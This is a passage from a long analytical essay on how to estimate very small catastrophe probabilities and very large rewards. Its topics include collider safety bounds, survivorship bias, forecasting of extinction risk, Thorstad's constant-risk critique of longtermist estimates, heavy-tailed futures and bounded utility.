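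RHIC had no record of its own, but cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly cross space, had already caused similar collisions. Jaffe and colleagues cite a calculation that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC was expected to add 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of vacuum decay over the machine's lifetime. (The 95% bound would be three times as large.)

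Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, apply the same argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They estimate that cosmic rays have produced as many collisions as 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and about 10³¹ in the visible universe. If each of these counts as a trial, the Earth's survival implies that the risk from one programme is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the survival of the stars lowers that limit to about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

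These bounds assume that cosmic-ray collisions have the same effects as collisions in the machine, which may not be true for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it produces may fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up against other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would gather in the gas that forms stars and later destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

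The resulting bounds depend heavily on which collisions can make a dangerous strangelet. They apply to RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

| Evidence | Assumption | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival | iron striking iron at lower energies can make one | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The Moon's survival | it takes heavier nuclei striking iron, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Moon's survival | it takes RHIC's energy, but iron striking iron is enough | 10⁻⁵ |
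| The Moon's survival | it takes both heavier nuclei and RHIC's energy | 1 |
| The rate of supernovae | it takes both, but strangelets last long enough to enter a star | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The rate of supernovae | strangelets decay before they enter a star | none |

Every row that mentions the Moon uses its survival as evidence, yet the bounds range from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1, and a bound of 1 rules nothing out. Jaffe and colleagues considered the worst-case assumptions bizarre or contrived and relied mainly on theory. One model of how strangelets might form gave a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for a typical dangerous one. But they conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone provided no fully satisfactory limit.

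Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that these figures are upper bounds and don't measure the actual risk, which may well be zero. He also objects that neither group worked out how much confidence the assumptions deserved. The physicists had also misinterpreted their own bounds. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of disasters over that period is one. The first draft of the Brookhaven review described bounds of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and left open what level of risk would be acceptable.

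Ellis and colleagues give several reasons to think that black holes made at the LHC would be harmless. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once. If some were stable and electrically charged, cosmic rays would already have made them too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions with no visible harm. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The argument has to be redone for more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did this in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

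According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), no published paper had turned the LHC argument into a probability. But Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who wrote the LHC safety report, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### Can survivors trust a safe past?

If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to record it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that our survival therefore gives a false sense of security. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a region that had escaped.

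For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom suggested looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice it. None of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed, and many very old stars still shine. Vacuum decay allows no such check, because it travels at the speed of light and would destroy us at the moment we saw it, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If a region survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes, a small τ means that nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Comparing this with a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

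That puts the natural risk below about 10⁻⁹ a year. The Brookhaven review claimed that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the calculation contains a basic error, because it assumes a catastrophe can destroy a planet before the planet exists. An asteroid can't do that, and a stray black hole is unlikely to stay nearby until a solar system forms. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so we can't infer anything about the danger from the Earth's age. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which could ruin a region before any planet formed there. But Kent also rejected the factor of 1,000, which is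 only 10 under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review. That change would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ even if the rest of the calculation were correct.

The worry about survivorship bias also applies to risks other than colliders. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this bias leads people to underestimate the rate of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and other events that can kill all observers. Suppose each generation faces a 10% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and nine in ten eruptions end all life. Only about 1.1% of the generations that a surviving species can look back on would have had an eruption. A survivor who took that frequency as the true rate would apparently underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of about nine.

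Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence, because survival is much more likely if eruptions are rare. If the chance of an eruption in each generation were 10%, the probability of life lasting 1,000 generations would be about 10⁻⁴¹, compared with about one in 20,000 if the chance were 1.1%. Someone who finds 11 eruptions in a record of 1,000 generations should take into account both the number of eruptions and the fact that life survived.

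The algebra is short. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each generation and q the chance that life survives one. The probability of a record with k eruptions in n generations, none of them fatal, is proportional to

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ.

The factor qᵏ is the same for every value of p, so it doesn't affect which value fits the evidence best. The rest of the formula is the one used to estimate a coin's bias from k heads in n tosses, which peaks at p = k/n. The two effects of survival therefore cancel, and the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate of the true one. If every eruption is fatal, k must be zero and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the 3/n rule again.

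The central question is whether we may count our own existence as evidence in this way. Thomas asks us to imagine a Martian who is in no danger from the Earth's volcanoes but knows their whole history. She should surely infer from the Earth's long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. It is hard to see why an Earthling who knows the same facts about the volcanoes should reach a different conclusion. If Thomas is right, our survival is evidence against frequent vacuum decay, and the tiny bound in the Brookhaven review needed no correction for survivorship bias.

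### The chance that the argument is wrong

Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in a safety argument, Kent found a flaw in their correction, and Thomas disputes that the original argument needed correcting. All of them, like the physicists, were careful. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show how to account for such failures.

Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the claim that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so P(X) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. Each of these is the probability of the condition multiplied by the probability of X given that condition:

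P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a flaw, and the risk is 10⁻⁴ if it does. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The total is about a hundred times the reported figure, and roughly 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the reported figure further would barely change the total.

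| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.00100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways a scientific argument can fail: through errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory failed because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

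There are rough statistics on how often calculations go wrong. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Journals retract only about six biomedical papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar and colleagues' argument takes around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

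These statistics give only a rough idea of P(not A). Most come from medicine, and many of the errors they count would not have changed a conclusion. Counting harmless errors as flaws raises P(not A) but lowers P(X|not A), because such errors seldom hide a real danger. Only the product of the two probabilities matters, and none of these statistics measures it.

A second, independent argument can reduce the product. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With the same 10⁻⁴ risk when no argument holds, the floor drops from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰. Ord and colleagues therefore praise the case about black holes at the LHC for its layers of argument. But truly independent arguments are hard to achieve. Kent notes that the bounds from cosmic rays rely on theory, so an error in the theory of strangelets might undermine both arguments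 at once.

### Where does the second term come from?

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(X|not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. For the LHC, they thought it would be overly bold to put it below 0.15% without a substantial argument. Multiplying 0.15% by a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw gives a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 10³³ times Mangano's figure. The average of the two would still be about half the larger one.

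Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that when Ord presented this reasoning, Mangano objected, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord answered that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. That reply isn't enough, because it doesn't settle which experiments do. The paper gives a better reply, that although nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, with no plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. The two risks cancel, as the opposite possibilities may do in Pascal's mugging. Colliders differ because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which they might cause disaster.

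Still, a flaw in a safety argument isn't evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues note that the assumptions that invalidate their own bounds don't make a dangerous strangelet more likely. If someone refuted the argument from the Moon, the theoretical reasons for doubting that such strangelets exist would remain. P(X|not A) is the risk a well-informed person would assign after learning that the argument had failed, and she might reasonably put it far below 0.15%.

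Evidence can establish a probability as small as one in 100 million for a winning lottery ticket. A fault in the machine or fraud by the staff is surely more likely than that, but a buyer with no inside knowledge has no reason to think either would favour her ticket over any other. Because of this symmetry among the tickets, her chance of winning remains about one in 100 million even if the draw is unfair. An untried experiment has no comparable symmetry from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the assumptions behind its risk estimate are wrong.

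Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own method is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ is correct, and a 10% chance that it is right and the true risk is 10⁻⁶. The overall risk is then about 10⁻⁷, still a hundred times the reported one.

Their formula follows from the axioms of probability, so the dispute is only about what numbers to put into it. It undermines any claim to have established a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ by argument, because the product of the last two terms would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰. By the 3/n rule, even showing from experience that arguments of a given quality fail less than once in a billion times would take three billion such arguments, all checked and found sound. The formula doesn't show that the LHC's risk was anywhere near 10⁻⁷.

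### Asking people

Someone therefore has to judge the second term, and many catastrophes have no detailed model, so the whole estimate is a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on public risk assessment, argues that we have no alternative to rough expert opinion when doing nothing is just one more option. That is true, but it leaves open how good expert opinion is about very small numbers.

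Forecasting tournaments usually grade people with a scoring rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that under the common quadratic rule, someone who reports a probability y when the true one is θ loses (y − θ)² on average, compared with reporting θ. Someone who reports 60% for a fair coin loses 0.01. For someone who reports one in a thousand for a one-in-a-million event, the loss is only about 0.000001, although the estimate is a thousand times too high. A forecaster who reports zero for that event will outscore one who reports the true probability, unless the event happens.

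Luck affects scores much more than penalties of this size do. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) considers a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off, competing with an imaginary one who knows every true probability. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. A tournament of that length could not identify forecasters who can tell 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁹.

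A logarithmic rule penalises extreme errors much more heavily, and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But the mechanisms in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* require a limit on penalties. Infinite values also cause trouble when researchers analyse forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) studied superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and avoided infinite values by replacing every forecast of zero with 0.001, so its analysis treated "impossible" and "one in a thousand" as the same forecast.

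How a question is asked may matter even more than the choice of rule. According to a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. That would turn a 5% risk into one in 20 million. The commenter suspects anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the numbers a question brings to mind. People asked for a percentage tend to think of figures between 1 and 99, while people shown a list of very rare events for comparison tend to think of tiny ones. Experts and superforecasters are probably less susceptible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change their answers by a factor of 1,000. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute listed finding better ways to elicit low probabilities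 among the problems it still had to work on.

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to get careful answers from experts and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the tournament's forecasts as the best that anyone could feasibly produce, describes how it worked. Participants considered 59 questions, first alone, then with others of their own type, and finally with access to the other groups' forecasts and arguments. They typically spent dozens of hours on it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, including extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers rewarded them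 for persuading one another.

Attempts to find out which group was more reliable have given conflicting results. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. But the experts did better on questions about AI progress whose answers are now known. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, they had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters had given 9.7%. The gap between the groups may also depend on the subject. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive reports that experts and superforecasters have so far been relatively close on the risks that AI poses to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

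None of this tests the forecasts of extinction themselves. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, which reviews ways to quantify such risks, quotes Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". Humanity's survival to 2101 would also be only weak evidence about whose forecasts were better. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 99% and the experts 94%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.05.

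## How well can the size of the reward be estimated?

A tenfold error in the reward distorts the ratio as much as a tenfold error in the probability. People who argue for preventing human extinction usually measure the reward by the number of lives that would follow if humanity survived. Published estimates of that number range from about thirty billion to 10⁵⁸.

### People multiplied by centuries

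Most of these estimates multiply the number of people who could live in a century by a number of centuries. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, first does this for a humanity that never leaves the Earth. Newberry assumes 11 billion lives a century, about the population the United Nations projects for 2100, for another million years, which gives about 10¹⁴ lives. The million years is a judgement based on how long humanity has already survived, how long mammal species typically last (one to ten million years), and how often mass extinctions occur (every 30 to 100 million years).

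Settling space raises both factors. The Sun gives out about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support 2 × 10¹⁹ lives a century, or about 10²⁷ lives over 2.5 billion years. Minds that run on computers might need far less energy per life, which would raise the figures further. Bostrom's estimates rest on the same kinds of assumptions.

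| Estimate | Future lives | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry, Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 11 billion lives a century for a million years |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | one billion lives a century for a billion years |
| Newberry, Solar System | 10²⁷ | people use the Sun's whole output for 2.5 billion years |
| Bostrom, other stars | 10³⁵ | one billion lives a century around each star |
| Bostrom, digital minds (2013) | 10⁵² | settlers of other stars run minds on computers |
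| Bostrom, digital minds (2014) | 10⁵⁸ | the same, with a later estimate of the computing power |

Bostrom's smallest and largest figures differ by 42 orders of magnitude. If the money for a project could instead save a thousand lives for certain, the project's break-even probability is 10⁻¹³ using the smallest figure and 10⁻⁵⁵ using the largest.

Even the multiplication can go wrong. For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies the Solar System's 2 × 10¹⁹ lives a century by the galaxy's roughly 10¹¹ stars. That gives about 10³⁰, but the draft, for which Newberry invites corrections, reports 10²⁵. An error of five orders of magnitude is easy to miss when nobody knows roughly what the answer should be.

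Bostrom estimates how many people could live, but the ratio requires the expected number. Newberry therefore weights each scenario by its probability, and notes that someone who gives full settlement of the Solar System a one-in-a-million chance still expects 10²¹ lives from it, ten million times the Earth-only figure. The expected number thus depends almost entirely on the most generous scenario and its small probability, so estimating the reward raises the original problem of multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number.

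### What a constant risk does to the future

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that these estimates ignore the risks that humanity will go on facing. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model, due to Toby Ord, in which the risk of extinction is the same in every century. Call it r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. If each century that humanity survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is

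v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

For small r this is close to v/r, so humanity can expect about 1/r more centuries. If the risk is 1% per century, the expected number is 99. If it is 20%, which Thorstad takes as typical of pessimists, the expected number is four. At 1%, the chance of lasting the ten million centuries in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate is about one in 10⁴³⁶⁴⁸.

In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad recalculates several estimates on this basis, generously assuming that the full population exists from the start.

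| Original estimate | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom, Earth only) | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| 10²⁷ (Solar System) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| 10³⁶ (Milky Way) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The larger populations still make a difference, but the billions of years contribute almost nothing.

Surprisingly, the model implies that the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth the value of this century plus the expected value of later ones, v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. Halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%, and eliminating this century's risk is worth v, the value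 of one century.

If the action instead lowers the risk by a fixed amount d, it is worth dv/r. The same reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, because whoever survives this century is then likely to perish in a later one. Suppose that an action lowers the risk by a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻¹¹, and that ten billion people live in each century. The expected gain is half a life at r = 20% and 100 lives at r = 0.1%. Bostrom's much larger totals assume that averting this century's catastrophe secures the whole future. Thorstad points out that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of no more than about two in a million in every century.

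Letting the value of a century grow over time makes the reward very large only when the risk per century, r, is already low. If the nth century is worth n² times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when r is 20%, and about five million when r is 0.02%. Assuming that we can act on every century at once doesn't make the reward very large either. At r = 20%, an action that cut the risk by 90% for all time would be worth 45 centuries.

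### How many people, and at what price?

The number of lives in a century is uncertain too. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Projections over many centuries deserve little confidence, because fertility could recover. But an estimate in which the Earth is filled to capacity for a billion years assumes a recovery without justification.

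Assumptions about settlement matter as much. Christian Tarsney models two ways of spending a million dollars: one produces a sure gain of 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other slightly increases humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. If settlers spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, the second option is better whenever the yearly risk of extinction is below 0.0135%. Thorstad changes one assumption, so that a new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to a star five light-years away. This slows expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to 0.00145%. At the old threshold, the sure gain is now about 500 times as valuable as the other option.

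Comparing lives with a budget also requires putting a price on them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth. With ten billion people for a million years, one of their three models gave a cost of $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the spending looks worthwhile by their standard. Thorstad uses a stricter standard of about $100, roughly what the best global health charities need to save a year of life. He also adds other extinction risks, at a total of 20% a century, which raises the cost to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, the range becomes $60,000 to $3.1 million.

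All these calculations give a future life the same weight as a present one. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people to the world is not in itself good, and astronomical evidence can't show whether they are right. If they are, extinction would still be terrible for the roughly eight billion people now alive, but the reward for preventing it would not grow with the number of future people the stars could support.

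### Could the danger pass?

Defenders of the large estimates can reply that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" after it gains the power to destroy itself, and becomes safe once it learns to control that power. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and s in every century afterwards. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk adds fr to the chance of surviving it. Humanity must then survive N − 1 more dangerous centuries before it reaches a safe future worth v(1 − s)/s. The main part of the action's value is therefore

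fr × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

Thorstad calculates the total for a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, measured in present centuries.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. The later risk would have to be about one in ten million a century to restore Bostrom's estimate of ten million centuries. By the 3/n rule, establishing that from experience would take thirty million centuries without a catastrophe.

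Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall in risk. Pessimists believe the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. Greater wisdom or unity might help, but a country with a twentieth of the world's people already has a twentieth of humanity's reason to prevent extinction, so unifying the world would multiply its incentive by only twenty, and China's or India's by less than seven.

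The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed argument. As people grow richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. He proves that, under certain conditions, the best allocation of resources drives the risk towards zero fast enough to leave a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad answers that the model blames consumption for the risk, while pessimists mostly blame technology, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. A system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also send them towards it. Countries also tend to underspend on protection that benefits everyone, so the best allocation may not be the actual one. (Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period.)

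These objections show that a large fall in risk is unproven, but the expected value can be high even if a fall is unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, uses two estimates of a constant annual extinction risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect about 1,000 more years if the risk is 0.1%, and about 10,000 if it is 0.01%. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same expectation, which is much closer to the lower estimate than to Stern's.

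The effect becomes extreme when the optimist thinks the risk is very low. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 20% a century and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The expected future is then about 10,000 centuries, almost all of it from the unlikely case, whereas using the average risk of 19.8% gives four centuries. This is a serious problem for Thorstad's tables, because each column treats r as known. But it doesn't justify the large estimates, because the expected length is now proportional to the 1% probability, and nobody has evidence that this probability should not be 0.001%.

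### When the average does not settle

Uncertainty about r can also make the expected size of the future infinite. If someone considers every constant risk per century between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability she assigns to humanity surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1). The expected number of centuries is then 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. The sum grows very slowly, so if nothing can last beyond ten million centuries, it is only about 16. But if the population grows in proportion to time, doubling that limit nearly doubles the expected total population, and with it the reward.

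Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the reality may be worse, because the future could be very bad as well as very good. The heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution has the same feature. In its simplest form, it gives a value v the probability density

1/(π(1 + v²)).

The curve is symmetric about 0, but its average is undefined. For large v, the value multiplied by its density is about 1/(πv), which shrinks too slowly for the total to converge, so the positive values contribute +∞ and the negative ones −∞. The sum from −M to M is 0, but the sum from −M to 2M is about 0.22 for any large M. Sampling doesn't help, because the average of a million independent draws is exactly as spread out as a single draw.

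Wilkinson argues that the real future resembles this by imagining that life spreads to places so far apart that no disaster can reach more than one of them. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant galaxies in this way. Each settlement has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another. When the two chances are equal, the probability that the total number of settlement-years exceeds v falls only as 1/√v, which is a heavier tail than the Cauchy distribution's. If the average life might be good or bad, the total value has heavy tails in both directions and no expected value.

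Few people would be confident that this story is true, but even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is leaves the expected value of the whole future undefined. Expected value theory then can't rank any two options. It doesn't even imply that two breakfast cereals with exactly the same prospects are equally good, or that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing when the choice doesn't affect the far future.

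One objection is that the universe may limit total value. On present physics, only about 20 billion galaxies are within our reach, and any cap on total value, however large, would give the distribution an average. Wilkinson replies that we don't know that growth must stop, and that his model never requires the total to be infinite. It does require the total to have no finite upper limit, which is much harder to accept than the claim that humanity might survive to some distant date. But assigning a probability of exactly zero to there being no such limit would be a bold claim about physics, and the argument needs only a real-number probability above zero.

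Wilkinson's repair is to line up each option's possible values from worst to best, cut off an equal small probability at each end, and average what is left. He then takes the limit of that average as the cuts shrink to zero. For the Cauchy distribution, the average is 0 however small the cuts are. To compare two options, he applies the same procedure to the difference between them, matching worst with worst, median with median and best with best. By this method, the cereals are equally good, and saving the child is better. Reducing the risk of extinction is an improvement if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, and makes things worse if the reverse is true.

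The repair needs a reason for cutting both ends equally, because cutting half as much from the top as from the bottom would again give the Cauchy distribution a value of about 0.22. Wilkinson's reason is that a symmetric gamble should be worth its midpoint, and only equal cuts always give that result. The theory also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, since one option can be better than another but stop being better when each is mixed with the same third prospect. Wilkinson adds that the repair might also fail under more complicated models of the future.

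The repair does not provide a finite reward. When the far future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however slight, outranks any finite benefit to people alive today. A planner would then need to know only whether the far future is likely to be good and whether her project raises or lowers the chance of reaching it. Those questions are still hard, since almost any action might raise or lower that chance. The ratio also becomes infinite, as in Pascal's wager, although every possible outcome is finite.

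### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists met a similar problem with climate change, where the reward is the loss a policy avoids. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) recounts the debate. In 2009, Martin Weitzman looked at 22 studies and warned of a small but significant chance that the world would warm by ten or even twenty degrees. His "dismal theorem" holds that if the uncertainty is heavy-tailed, and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite unless something caps it.

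A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose that every degree of warming doubles the loss and the chance of exceeding T degrees is 1/T³. Suppose also that the loss stops growing beyond some temperature. The expected loss is then at least the capped loss multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

| Loss stops growing at | Chance of exceeding that | Loss at that point | Expected loss is at least |
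|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 1 in 1,000 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 20 degrees | 1 in 8,000 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 131 |
| 40 degrees | 1 in 64,000 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 17 million |

With the heavy tail, the cap largely determines the answer. If the probability followed a bell curve instead of 1/T³, it would eventually fall much faster than the loss rises, and moving the cap from 20 to 40 degrees could make almost no difference. An obvious choice for the cap is the value of everything humanity could lose, but estimates of that value range from thirty billion lives to 10⁵⁸.

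William Nordhaus replied that a catastrophe on this scale would require the climate to be improbably sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage to be improbably high, and governments to be improbably complacent as the danger became obvious. Multiplying these small probabilities together wouldn't refute the theorem, because a millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite. The point about complacency is a stronger objection, because if governments can still respond when warming reaches five degrees, the probability of the most extreme outcomes falls by a much larger proportion than that of moderate ones, and the tail may no longer be heavy.

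Nordhaus also warned that anyone who accepted Weitzman's theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over endless infinitely bad possibilities. Rendall agrees that a literally infinite loss would make the theorem useless. Even cutting emissions has some tiny chance of causing a depression that leads to nuclear war, so every policy would have an infinite expected loss. Rendall thinks Weitzman meant only that the loss is large enough for an improbable disaster to dominate the decision.

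Weitzman replied that when two forecasts are equally credible, the alarming one should count for more. He compared the choice to fire insurance. In Rendall's version, a policy costs $200 and has a payout worth $500,000. The buyer thinks it 60% likely that the chance of a fire is one in 10,000 and 40% likely that it is one in 1,000. The policy's expected value is $230, so she should buy it even though she thinks the lower chance of fire is more likely. But this conclusion depends on knowing what the payout is worth. If it were worth a fifth less, $400,000, the policy's expected value would be $184 and she should refuse it. Estimates of the loss from extinction differ by far more than a fifth.

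### Does a ceiling on value settle the matter?

With an upper limit on utility, de Blanc's divergent sums converge, and so do Wilkinson's if there is also a lower limit. For example, let the utility of saving n lives be

Kn/(K + n).

This is almost exactly n when n is much smaller than K and almost exactly K when n is much larger. The next table gives the break-even probability for a project that costs as much as saving a thousand lives.

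| Ceiling K | Reward of 10¹⁶ lives | 10³⁵ lives | 10⁵⁸ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| none | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻³² | 10⁻⁵⁵ |

With a ceiling of 10¹², the decision no longer depends on which of Bostrom's figures is right, so we can make it without waiting for discoveries about digital minds or the number of reachable galaxies. But the threshold is now close to 1,000/K, where K is the ceiling, so raising K from 10¹² to 10²⁰ lowers the threshold by a factor of up to 100 million.

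K describes how much someone cares about further lives once there are already very many, so evidence about the future can't determine it. She could try to find K, her ceiling, by working out the lowest chance of the best possible future she would accept in place of saving a thousand lives for certain. If her answer is one in a billion, K is 10¹². But that answer is already the break-even probability, so she has decided which gambles to take and derived K from that decision.

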